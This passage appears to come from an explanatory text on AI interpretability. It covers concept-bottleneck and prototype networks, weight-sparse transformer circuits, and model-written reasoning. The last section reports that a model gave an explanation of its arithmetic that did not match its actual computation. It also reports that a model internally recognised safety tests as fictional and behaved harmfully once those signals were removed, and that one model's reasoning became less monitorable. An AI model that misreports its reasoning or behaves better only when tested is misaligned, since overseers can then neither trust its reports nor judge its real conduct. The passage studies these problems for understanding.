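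Somebody has to label the concepts in the training photographs. With 10,000 photographs and 50 concepts, that is 500,000 labels, or almost 700 hours' work at five seconds each. The network can also lose accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Suppose two equally common species make up 2% of the photographs and match on all 50 concepts. The second model can only guess between them, so it gets half of these photographs wrong and loses one percentage point of accuracy. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Fuseini and Alhassan Mumuni give concept bottlenecks as an example of building explanations into training, and warn that some techniques of this sort reduce accuracy.

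A network can sometimes avoid this loss of accuracy by encoding extra information in its concept scores. If it gives "yellow breast" a score of 0.81 for one of the two species and 0.79 for the other, the second model can use the difference to tell them apart. This restores the accuracy but makes the explanation false, because the breasts are equally yellow. Allowing only yes or no for each concept makes this much harder. Even when the scores carry no extra information, the first step remains unexplained, because an ordinary network still classifies the breast as yellow or not.

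Prototype networks need no list of concepts. During training, the network selects small patches of the training photographs as typical of each species. To classify a new photograph, it compares parts of the photograph with these patches, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results. If the head matches a sparrow's head with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and the wing matches with 0.6 and a weight of 1, the sparrow gets 2.4 points. The explanation consists of pairs of pictures that a person can compare.

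The sum is easy to follow, but an ordinary neural network computes the similarities. Two patches may count as similar because of their colour, texture or lighting, and the pictures alone don't show which. A prototype network may also lose accuracy if species differ mainly in how their parts are arranged, because it scores each part separately.

Both designs suit tasks with a limited number of possible answers. A language model would need concepts for nearly everything people write about, so labelling them all by hand is impractical. Another approach is to restrict the network's connections and let it learn its own concepts. Seet and colleagues describe a method that penalises connections between distant neurons during training. It made networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

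### Transformers with few connections

The most detailed results of this kind come from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

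The example with three arrows shows why this could discourage superposition. The arrows contain five nonzero numbers, one for A and two each for B and C. Giving each feature its own unit requires a third unit but only three nonzero numbers. Separate units are therefore better when connections are scarce and units are plentiful.

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers invented 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in computer code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

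On average, the circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Removing just the circuit for a task severely damaged the network's performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person can check nearly everything that affects them.

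A second circuit determines whether a list in a program needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, the model correctly closes a ten-token list with one opening bracket, which averages 0.1, or two, which average 0.2. But in a list of 40 tokens, two opening brackets average only 0.05, so the model closes one bracket when it should close two. A stray opening bracket in a comment can cause the opposite mistake. If it is the second opening bracket in 12 tokens, the average is 0.17, and the model closes two brackets when the list needs one.

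The researchers predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the complete model made them. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because they had not seen these errors before. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which shows that understanding a small model can sometimes reveal something about models that are harder to read.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. A sparse model can in principle predict as well as a given dense one, but a developer with a fixed budget will get a much worse model by choosing a sparse one. Removing more weights from a network of fixed size also makes it predict worse, but enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its readability.

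Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep their sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large language models have many billions. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. The circuits they interpreted by hand were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit's main parts and some supporting ones have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Larger models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

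They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one, training the two side by side with a translation between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. This approach would avoid the loss of performance, because the dense model still makes the predictions. But the sparse model would then be a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, and that explanation may be wrong.

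*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes the idea further by explaining single weights. It covers a sparse model of computer code, a sparse and a dense model of simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted, far more than in the dense ones. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, since a missing connection does nothing. In a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, this alone would make 99.9% of the weights interpretable, so the interpretable share of the nonzero weights is more informative. As with the questions in a forest, explaining most connections one at a time doesn't explain what they do together.

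### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also write out its reasoning in ordinary language, either before it answers or afterwards if asked. Reading this reasoning is easier than examining the network's activations, but the network produces it in the same way as any other text. Nothing requires it to describe the computation correctly unless training includes checking it against the activations.

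Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case where a model's explanation of its reasoning didn't match its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Their graph of the model's computation showed two parallel processes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. People learn this method at school, and the training texts contain many explanations of it. The model had learned to explain addition from those texts, separately from learning to add.

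The explanation of the sum came after the answer, so it could not have influenced the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, because the network reads its own earlier tokens when it produces the next ones. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this when they removed the ten most active lens directions at each token. The model's answers to school mathematics problems got much worse when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out the steps first. The written steps seem to have replaced some of the computation the model would otherwise have done internally.

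Written reasoning can leave something out even when it helps to produce the answer. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens, which suggests that the network represented the situation as a test. Such assessments could appear in the lens without appearing in the text. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways it had not before. Someone who had read only the text would have had too favourable an impression of how the model behaves outside a test.

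In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning people were less able to detect what the model was doing by reading what it wrote.

Written reasons can still be useful if someone tests them. If the bank's language model wrote that the woman's loan was too large for her income, the officer could submit the same application for €7,000. If the model still rejected it, the stated reason would be at best incomplete. An approval would show that the size of the loan mattered, but not that the stated reason described how the model had reached its decision.
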